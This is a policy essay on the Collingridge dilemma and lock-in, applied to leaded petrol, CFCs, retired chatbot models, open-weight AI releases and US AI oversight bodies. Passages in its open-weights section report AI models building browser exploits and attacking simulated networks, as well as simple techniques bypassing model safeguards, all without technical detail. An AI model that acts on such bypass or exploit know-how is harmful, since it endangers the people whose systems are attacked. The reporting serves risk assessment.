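A country that keeps its lead in AI may still come to regret some of the systems its people use, and by then they may depend on those systems too heavily to give them up. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. An education ministry deciding in 2022 whether to build lessons around chatbots could easily have said no, but it had no evidence of how they would affect learning. Ten years later it might have that evidence,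 but removing chatbots might then mean replacing textbooks, rewriting exams and retraining teachers.

One of Collingridge's own cases was a pattern in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Large power stations take many years to build, and planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they built enough to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, for instance by installing electric heating, and demand rose to match it. The forecast appeared right, and planners made the next one the same way.

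An example with invented numbers shows why the planners' caution seemed sensible. Suppose demand in ten years will be either 100 or 140 units, with equal probability. An idle unit of capacity costs 1 and a missing unit costs 5, because a shortage would last until new stations were ready. Building for 100 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 × 5 = 100, while building for 140 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 × 1 = 20, so planners build for 140. If they could add small plants within months, a missing unit might cost only 0.5. Building for 100 would then have an expected cost of 0.5 × 40 × 0.5 = 10, and planners could add more if demand turned out to be high. Faster construction would make a wrong forecast much less expensive, even if forecasts were no more accurate.

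Collingridge doubted that anyone could reliably predict the effects of a new technology, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. That favours many small units over a few large ones, and several competing technologies over one. It also favours low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. However, small units give up economies of scale. Genus and Stirling say that he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could gain real influence. He wanted the interest groups involved to share power and each have a veto, which would make a bad decision harder to take but could also make it harder to reverse.

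### What holds a technology in place

The political theorist Langdon Winner similarly wrote in 1980 that choices become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes this passage to explain why it examines early American hearings on AI. Leaded petrol shows how this happens. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines, but these suffered from "knock", which occurs when fuel ignites too soon. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that adding a lead compound to petrol prevented knock, and in 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make the compound.

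Other people then made *complementary investments*, buying or building things that worked with the additive. Lead also protected the valves in some engines, so the owners of those engines came to need it. When British drivers were switching to unleaded petrol in 1989, dealers could adjust suitable cars for £10 to £20, according to Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989*, but some older engines could not run on unleaded at all.

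Alternatives also disappeared, along with the knowledge of how to use them. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a blend of petrol and 30 per cent alcohol. He praised the blend for burning cleanly, but thought alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that people had forgotten the alternatives to lead by the 1960s. When Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had studied it before.

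The owners of leaded petrol had the money and influence to defend it. For about forty years, General Motors and Ethyl conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive's health effects. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous. *Entrapment in large technology systems* argues that large technologies need contracts, financiers and political support before anyone will build them, and that these commitments can keep an inferior technology in use long after people should have abandoned it. Collingridge also blamed competition, because firms and countries may race to improve one technology without exploring others.

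A technology may also become more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call *increasing returns*. Brian Arthur published a simple model of this in 1989. Suppose half of all buyers would pay $10 more for technology A, half would pay $10 more for technology B, and each existing user of a technology adds 10 cents to its value. Once B has over 100 more users than A, everyone buys B from then on, even people who prefer A. If buyers arrive in random order, one technology will gain such a lead after about 10,000 purchases on average. Nobody can predict which one it will be, and it need not be the one that would have served people better in the long run. Economists call such a process path-dependent, because the outcome depends on the order of early events, and they call the result *lock-in*.

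### Did the world choose the wrong keyboard?

The best-known supposed example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economist Paul David traced the layout to early American typewriters, whose type bars tended to jam. He argued that the layout outlasted the jamming because typists learned the layout they would find at work, and employers bought machines that typists could already use. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

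Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in 1990. They found that the Navy had not compared the two groups of typists fairly and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the tests. They put more trust in a 1956 study for the US government, in which ten typists needed more than 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed. When these typists continued training alongside ten who used QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved more. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at about 2 to 6 per cent.

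If typing on Dvorak is 4 per cent faster than on QWERTY, someone who spends 100 hours retraining has to type for about 2,500 hours to get that time back. A full-time typist could do this in a year or two, but someone who types for an hour a day would need nearly seven years. It can therefore be reasonable to keep using QWERTY even if Dvorak is better. For Liebowitz and Margolis, lock-in is a harm that policy can fix only if switching to a known alternative would be worthwhile and people still don't switch. Computer users can now change their keyboard layout in the settings, but few do, which suggests that the benefit is small.

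This test leaves out what people would have gained if the better layout had come first. That loss could be real even if nobody can recover it now, but measuring it would require knowing how fast people would type today after a century of improvements to Dvorak's layout, keyboards and training courses. Claims that society has locked itself into the wrong kind of AI face the same difficulty, since developers have spent far less on the alternatives. The case against leaded petrol was easier to make because scientists could measure the lead in people's blood.

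### How governments removed leaded petrol and CFCs

Governments eventually phased out leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Both had been in everyday use around the world.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | About 1930 |
| Prominent warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| First major American restrictions | 1973 | 1978 |
| End of general use worldwide | 2021, for road vehicles | 2010, with small exemptions |
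| Lasting damage | Lead in soil, and permanent harm to children who were exposed | Gases that destroy ozone for decades after their release |

Catalytic converters did much to end the use of leaded petrol. American carmakers began fitting them in the mid-1970s to reduce other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol, while the cars that needed lead gradually wore out. Probe International's *The Leaded Gasoline Case Study* (2011) describes how American companies shifted leaded petrol to export markets as sales at home declined, before a final ban on producing it in 1996. BusinessLIVE's *New obstacles arise as EVs get going* (2021) reported that the fuel met its "official demise" in the week before 5 September 2021, after Algeria had become the last country to stop selling it for cars. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

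Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly once countries phased out leaded petrol, but people already harmed did not fully recover. Sutton's history of the fuel describes Herbert Needleman's study of thousands of children's milk teeth, which found that the children most exposed to lead had IQ scores four points lower on average. Needleman and Gee report that such effects are mostly permanent and that lead concentrations in soil remain high. It can therefore be possible to repeal or ban something but not to undo much of the damage it caused.

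Countries removed CFCs faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence worsened and substitutes improved, governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. They had written the treaty so that they could tighten its schedule without negotiating another one, much as Collingridge would have advised. The phase-out was also easier because relatively few companies made the gases and some of them could profit from selling substitutes.

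The main CFCs stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years. According to a 2022 scientific assessment backed by the United Nations, the ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 condition only in about 2066. Some of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Was ignorance really the problem?

Leaded petrol fits only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it was hard to remove but experts foresaw the harm at the start. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. Industry representatives replied that nobody had shown a danger to the public. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 workers and found no good grounds for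 a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged the government to continue the research, but the government never did.

More than fifty years later, John McEvoy reviewed the evidence in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. He judged that scientists still had not proved that everyday exposure was harmful. But waiting for proof might allow irreversible damage to children, so he compared the costs of different ways to reduce exposure and suggested that a government might pay for a cheap one as insurance. Sunstein later proposed a very similar idea, paying a premium while waiting for more information.

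*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is often weaker than his best-known statement of it suggests. A new machine may pollute in a familiar way, so regulators can predict the damage. Even when accidents are hard to predict, control can remain strong if a technology depends on a limited number of well-run facilities, as nuclear power does. CFCs were a harder case because nobody knew at first that they destroyed ozone. According to the article, control is also likely to be difficult when harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is as loosely defined as AI.

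*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about timing, knowledge and power behind the dilemma, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also says he did not consider it insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out, which are to make regulation flexible or to try to predict early how people will live with a technology. Collingridge preferred flexibility, but the two can work together. A regulator who can predict one likely harm knows what to watch for, even if other harms come as a surprise.

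### The protest over GPT-4o

Some users have reacted to changes in AI products in this predictable way. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users described the change as the death of their companion. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

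*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest against GPT-4o's removal. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Many users also objected to no longer being able to choose which model they used. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people cared strongly but not how many ChatGPT users did.

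OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but most users had no subscription and could not choose it, and 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is still hundreds of thousands of people. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the protest's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Many users argued that the newer models did not adequately replace GPT-4o. The protest had brought the model back once, for about six months, but did not bring it back again.

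OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on a single day because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this. GPT-4o's users had no other supplier, whereas drivers could keep using leaded petrol as long as any refiner would sell it. The users' protest is therefore evidence that organised users can delay a withdrawal, and weaker evidence that they can prevent one. A government that ordered a company to withdraw a model would probably face similar anger. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) links attachment to people's acceptance of regulation, and quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" after losing the old model.

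### Changing models and doing without AI

None of these users had to give up AI, because ChatGPT kept running with another model. Developers regularly retire old models, and a business that buys access over the internet can often switch by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. Switching may take more work if the business has adapted its instructions to the old model's habits, or if a regulator approved a product with that model inside it. But all the leading chatbots accept ordinary language, so people can apply most of what they learned using one to another.

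Doing without AI is harder, and researchers have less evidence about it. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days. The participants put off some tasks, gave up others and accepted lower standards in their writing. One junior programmer admitted to being "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several participants also understood their work better and felt it was more their own. The researchers had chosen people who depended heavily on these tools, and four days was too short to show whether they would have adapted.

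Programmers seem to have become more dependent on AI tools as the tools have improved. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, researchers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of work by Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. The study, described in *Beyond Code* (2025), covered only a short period. By February 2026, METR was having trouble recruiting programmers for an experiment that required them to do some tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of its participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This measures reluctance rather than inability, but holding back tasks also makes inability harder for researchers to measure.

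The clearest evidence about education comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without it, but scored 17 per cent lower than them on a later exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The design of the software therefore mattered as well as the decision to use AI, and a school that had chosen the ordinary chatbot could correct its mistake without banning chatbots.

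Public services provide weaker evidence. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024. It reported in 2025 that users estimated saving 26 minutes a day and that 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it. One department's evaluation found no clear evidence of higher productivity. These results show that officials like the tool, but not that a benefits office or tax authority would fail without it. That would depend on whether the office still had enough trained staff and a working procedure to fall back on.

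A 2025 study of Polish hospitals by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that professionals may lose skills quickly after they start using AI. It examined experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the hospitals introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, and other changes may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, withdrawing the AI would leave patients worse off for a time than if the hospitals had never used it.

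When something goes wrong, changing models may be enough, or it may be necessary to give up AI. A regulator can order a hospital to replace a model that gives bad medical advice with a better one, but switching does not help if every model weakens its users' skills. Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model gives each sector a single probability of being unable to go back. That probability should be much lower for faults that switching can fix than for faults that every AI model shares. Collingridge's advice would be to keep both corrections possible by using more than one supplier and having staff regularly work without AI. For the Polish hospitals, that would mean doing some examinations without AI so that doctors keep their skills, even though they might miss growths that AI would have helped them find.

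## Can released model weights be taken back?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw the model the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, because anyone with a copy can keep running it, alter it or pass it on without asking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban the people responsible or repair a failed safeguard. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards.

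Copies of released model weights may last far longer than the danger they add. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and people kept sharing them after Meta asked websites to take them down. Nobody can recall those copies, but they pose little danger now because anyone can download much better models.

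### How much danger does a release add?

*Marginal risk* is the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with web searches, closed models and other published weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

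Whether a model seems safe to release can depend on which other models it is compared with. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how well the model knew practical information that could help someone do dangerous work in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Publishing gpt-oss-120b probably gave such a person little that was new, because open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. A comparison with the closed model alone would have seemed a reason to withhold the weights.

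The marginal risk from releasing a model may also be temporary, even though copies of the model last forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a newly published model does 10 units of harm a month, and that another developer will publish an equally capable model in six months regardless. The first release then adds harm for only six months, or 60 units in total. The total is smaller if defenders learn to stop the attacks, and larger if cheaper computing lets more people carry them out.

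| Monthly harm, starting at 10 | Total if an equal model follows in six months | Total if none ever follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60 | No limit |
| Halves every six months | 43 | 87 |
| Doubles every year | 72 | No limit |

If another developer releases the weights of an equally capable model six months later, recalling the first model at that point would prevent nothing, even if it were possible. The permanence of a release matters most when nobody else would have published a similar model and defences do not improve.

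This way of counting can miss the harm that several releases make possible together. If three developers each expect the others to publish a similar model soon, each can conclude that its own release adds little risk, even though none of the models would be public if all three held back. Earlier releases also become part of the baseline, so a long series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the one before, can make a great deal of harm possible without any single release looking reckless. The added benefit of a release also shrinks when a similar model is expected soon, because users lose little by waiting for it.

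### Does the danger fade or grow?

Published weights do not change, but people find better ways to use them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself understates the danger, which depends on the whole system of model, tools and freedom to act. A model that was harmless at release may therefore become harmful once someone builds better software around it. Powerful models also become easier to run privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

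Defenders can also make an old model less dangerous, as an experiment with the Firefox and Chrome browsers illustrates. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit the interval between when a browser's developers publish a security fix and when users receive it. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. It failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

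The most recent attacks on Firefox had also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Anyone can still run GLM-5.3, but attacking an updated Firefox should now be harder. Ament and colleagues recommend getting fixes to users faster, which would also protect them against later models.

Software fixes protect only the people who install them. Sanabria observed in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that opportunistic attackers could still rely on flaws that had been known for years. Biology is a harder case because a software fix can be sent out overnight, while developing a vaccine for a new pathogen and giving it to people takes months at best. Dangerous biological knowledge in a published model could therefore stay dangerous for much longer than an attack on a browser.

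### What tests and incidents have revealed

Published models have stayed within several months of the best closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result for one of the models AISI assessed, judging that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model released in February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

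Released models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the best closed models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3's successor did much better, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better defended networks. The simulations lack some protections that a well-run company would have, so they do not show how often a real attack would succeed.

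Safeguards did little to restrain these models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the joint evaluation. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests support the same conclusion.

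There is much less evidence of actual misuse. Sanabria found attackers using AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks, but little sign that they regularly used it to find new flaws. Booz Allen lists several intrusions run largely by AI, including an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025. The spies used Anthropic's own closed model, so the case is not evidence against open weights. Comparisons between open and closed models are also uneven, because Anthropic could detect the campaign by seeing how its customers used the model, whereas nobody sees what a criminal does with a private copy.

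In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from earlier in the autumn that even publishing Anthropic's most feared model in April would have sped up existing trends without transforming them. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Then researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert still largely defends his view but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures do not settle whether he was right, because defenders also search for flaws, and finding one is only the first step in an attack.

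### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer may be able to make a model safer to publish by removing dangerous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject but about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed with less than a tenth as much text.

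But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so a search tool might undo much of the protection. GLM-5.3 is also about 46 times as large, and a larger model might piece together knowledge that its developers had filtered out. Filtering is less suited to hacking than to biology because programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix a flaw that attackers need to exploit it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did the opposite and deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws.

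### What withholding can cost

A developer that keeps its weights private can publish them later, so withholding is much easier to reverse than publishing. Withholding can still cause permanent losses. Some safety research, including work by AISI staff, requires direct access to a model's weights, and researchers cannot recover the years they spend without it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet because outsiders could study and improve it. The comparison is fair for research and customization but weaker for security. A programmer can correct a faulty open-source program and send everyone the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

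Withholding weights also lets a few companies decide who may use the best tools. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive AI as well. Users lose some independence, because only a company that runs its own copy can be sure the supplier will not change the model or switch it off.

If American developers withhold their weights, customers who want an open model may build on Chinese ones. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 after customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. In Amazon's (2026) published results, Ergo solved 65 per cent of the tasks in the company's own software test, compared with 59 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 85 per cent for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. Kimi was ahead on eight of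 the nine public tests.

Since Kimi was already available, Ergo probably gave attackers little that was new, though Amazon's results cover coding, science and office work, not hacking. An American bank that refuses to run Chinese models may have gained much more. A release can have a small marginal risk and a large marginal benefit when people who would misuse the model already have alternatives that legitimate users don't.

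Dependence on Chinese open models is also less complete than dependence on a foreign service. Moonshot cannot take back a copy of Kimi that an American company has downloaded, so the irreversibility that helps criminals also protects the company. It still relies on Moonshot for better versions and may struggle to find faults hidden in the weights.

### Learning before publishing

Under *staged release*, a developer widens access in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide whether to take the next one. It does not have to choose at once between secrecy and publication.

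| Form of access | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | How selected experts use the model | It can end access, provided nobody has copied the weights |
| Public service with safeguards | How people use and try to misuse the model at scale | It can repair safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model |
| Delayed publication | Whatever tests reveal before the release date | It can cancel until that date, but not afterwards |
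| Immediate publication | Only what its own earlier tests revealed | Nothing |

Anthropic used the first two forms in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike among the partners, which were to use the model to secure important software before attackers had a similar one. The partners could use the model without receiving its weights, so Anthropic avoided Meta's mistake with LLaMA. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

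Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. When someone asks about certain sensitive topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a second version, Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions never used the weaker model. Anthropic expected to block some harmless requests at first and to correct this after launch, which it could do because it still ran the model.

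The head start was short. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models was making the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions pointless. He was right that Anthropic could not keep such abilities from attackers for long, but defenders could still use the head start to find and fix flaws. Nobody knows how much harm this prevented, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

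On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published them under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones that Anthropic and OpenAI place on their most capable hacking models. The delay gave the partners some time to find flaws, but Z.ai could not force anyone who downloaded the weights to use the safeguards it had improved in that time.

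Delaying publication to test a model is worthwhile only if the tests are good enough and the developer would act on the results. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 10 a month for the next six months, after which an equally good one will be available, and there is a 10 per cent chance that publishing it would cause lasting harm of 600. The expected value of publishing now is 60 − 0.1 × 600 = 0. If a one-month test would detect 60 per cent of dangerous models, and the developer would withhold those, there is a 94 per cent chance that the model is published and a 4 per cent chance that it is published and dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.94 × 50 − 0.04 × 600 = 23. A three-month test that detected 90 per cent would be worth slightly less, about 21, because users would miss more of the benefit. If the developer would publish regardless of the result, the one-month delay would be worth 50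 − 60 = −10, which is less than publishing now.

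## What is lost when a government cuts its capacity to oversee AI?

A government that wanted to test models itself before their release would need oversight capacity, which is easy to neglect while nothing has gone wrong. People who want looser AI rules have an interest in that capacity, as do people who want stricter ones. Officials who cannot judge how dangerous a model is cannot set a sensible limit. They also cannot tell when a limit has stopped being useful or what should replace it. The American ban on supersonic flight lasted so long partly because officials lacked this kind of knowledge.

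In the earlier example of a hypothetical technology, a ban was worth 28 when the government could reverse either choice, and all of that was option value. Suppose the government has too few people to be sure of finding out whether the technology is harmful, and finds out only with probability *c*. The ban is then worth 28*c*, and allowing the technology first is worth 28*c* − 2. If cuts reduce *c* from 90 to 40 per cent, the country loses 14 whether it started by banning the technology or by allowing it.

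### How fast capacity goes and comes back

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Part of oversight capacity | How quickly a government can lose it | How quickly it can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Weeks, through dismissals or better offers elsewhere | Months for a few people, years for a full team |
| Secure facilities | Slowly, unless another agency takes them over | A year or more, including security clearances for staff |
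| Legal powers | A day if they rest on a president's order, longer if they rest on a statute | Days by order, often years by statute |
| Access to companies | At once, if it is voluntary | Weeks or months, if the companies are willing |
| Institutional memory | As soon as the people who have it leave | Only by doing the work again |

Lawfare reports that the White House had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, a year after President Biden began a drive to recruit them. Four months later, the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that housed the government's AI testers. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires with little job protection. They make up a larger share of a new agency than of an old one, so dismissing them most affects work in fields the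 government has only just begun to learn about.

Legal powers can be lost even faster. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the government later abandoned a proposed rule that would have made developers report on their most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Replacing the rule with a statute could take years, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

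The longer an office would take to rebuild, the stronger the case for keeping it even when it seems to have little to do. Suppose an office costs $10 million a year and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will suddenly need it. If rebuilding takes three years, closing the office saves money only if each year of uninformed decisions would cost less than $67 million (10 ÷ (0.05 × 3)). If rebuilding took three months, that threshold would be $800 million. This calculation leaves out the cost of rebuilding.

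### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already closed one office of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical advice. OTA had about 200 staff at its peak and cost about $22 million a year by the end. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. For each study, OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, worked for a year or two, and described the likely effects of several policies without recommending one.

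OTA published about 750 studies, some of which influenced the law. In 1979 it found that vaccinating elderly people against pneumococcal pneumonia would be good value, and in 1981 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for the vaccine. In 1983 it found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

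Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress itself. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) complained that its reports arrived too late and repeated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives resented OTA's doubts about President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Congress withdrew OTA's funding in 1995, and the office closed that September.

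The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reverse the closure just by funding the office again. But in 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against giving it $2.5 million, and a House proposal for $6 million the following year was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Even its supporters usually had more urgent things to fund than an office that might improve decisions years later.

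Other bodies replaced part of OTA. GAO, Congress's auditing office, tried its first technology assessment in 2002. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of 49 people, which soon grew to more than 100 and has since assessed several uses of AI. Also in 2019, a National Academy of Public Administration study commissioned by Congress recommended strengthening GAO and Congress's research service instead of reviving OTA. GAO's work lacks the backing of a bipartisan board of legislators, so members of Congress have less of a stake in the results. Still, by 2026 Congress had recovered much of OTA's analytical capacity, after a 24-year gap in which the internet changed most of what Congress legislates on. Nobody can show which laws would have been better if OTA had survived, and Congress had often ignored its reports.

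### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

What happened to the government's AI testers is harder to classify than the closure of OTA, which was complete. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute after Biden's October 2023 order, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly published test results for one model from each company.

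The institute survived, although in February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that planned dismissals at NIST would gut it, and Fortune (2025) wrote that it was "effectively done for". In June the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

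This changed the centre's mission, and by several measures its capacity grew afterwards. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of participating companies to five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the centre had kept testing even though people had expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI.

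The damage came later and took other forms, including the loss of two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in.

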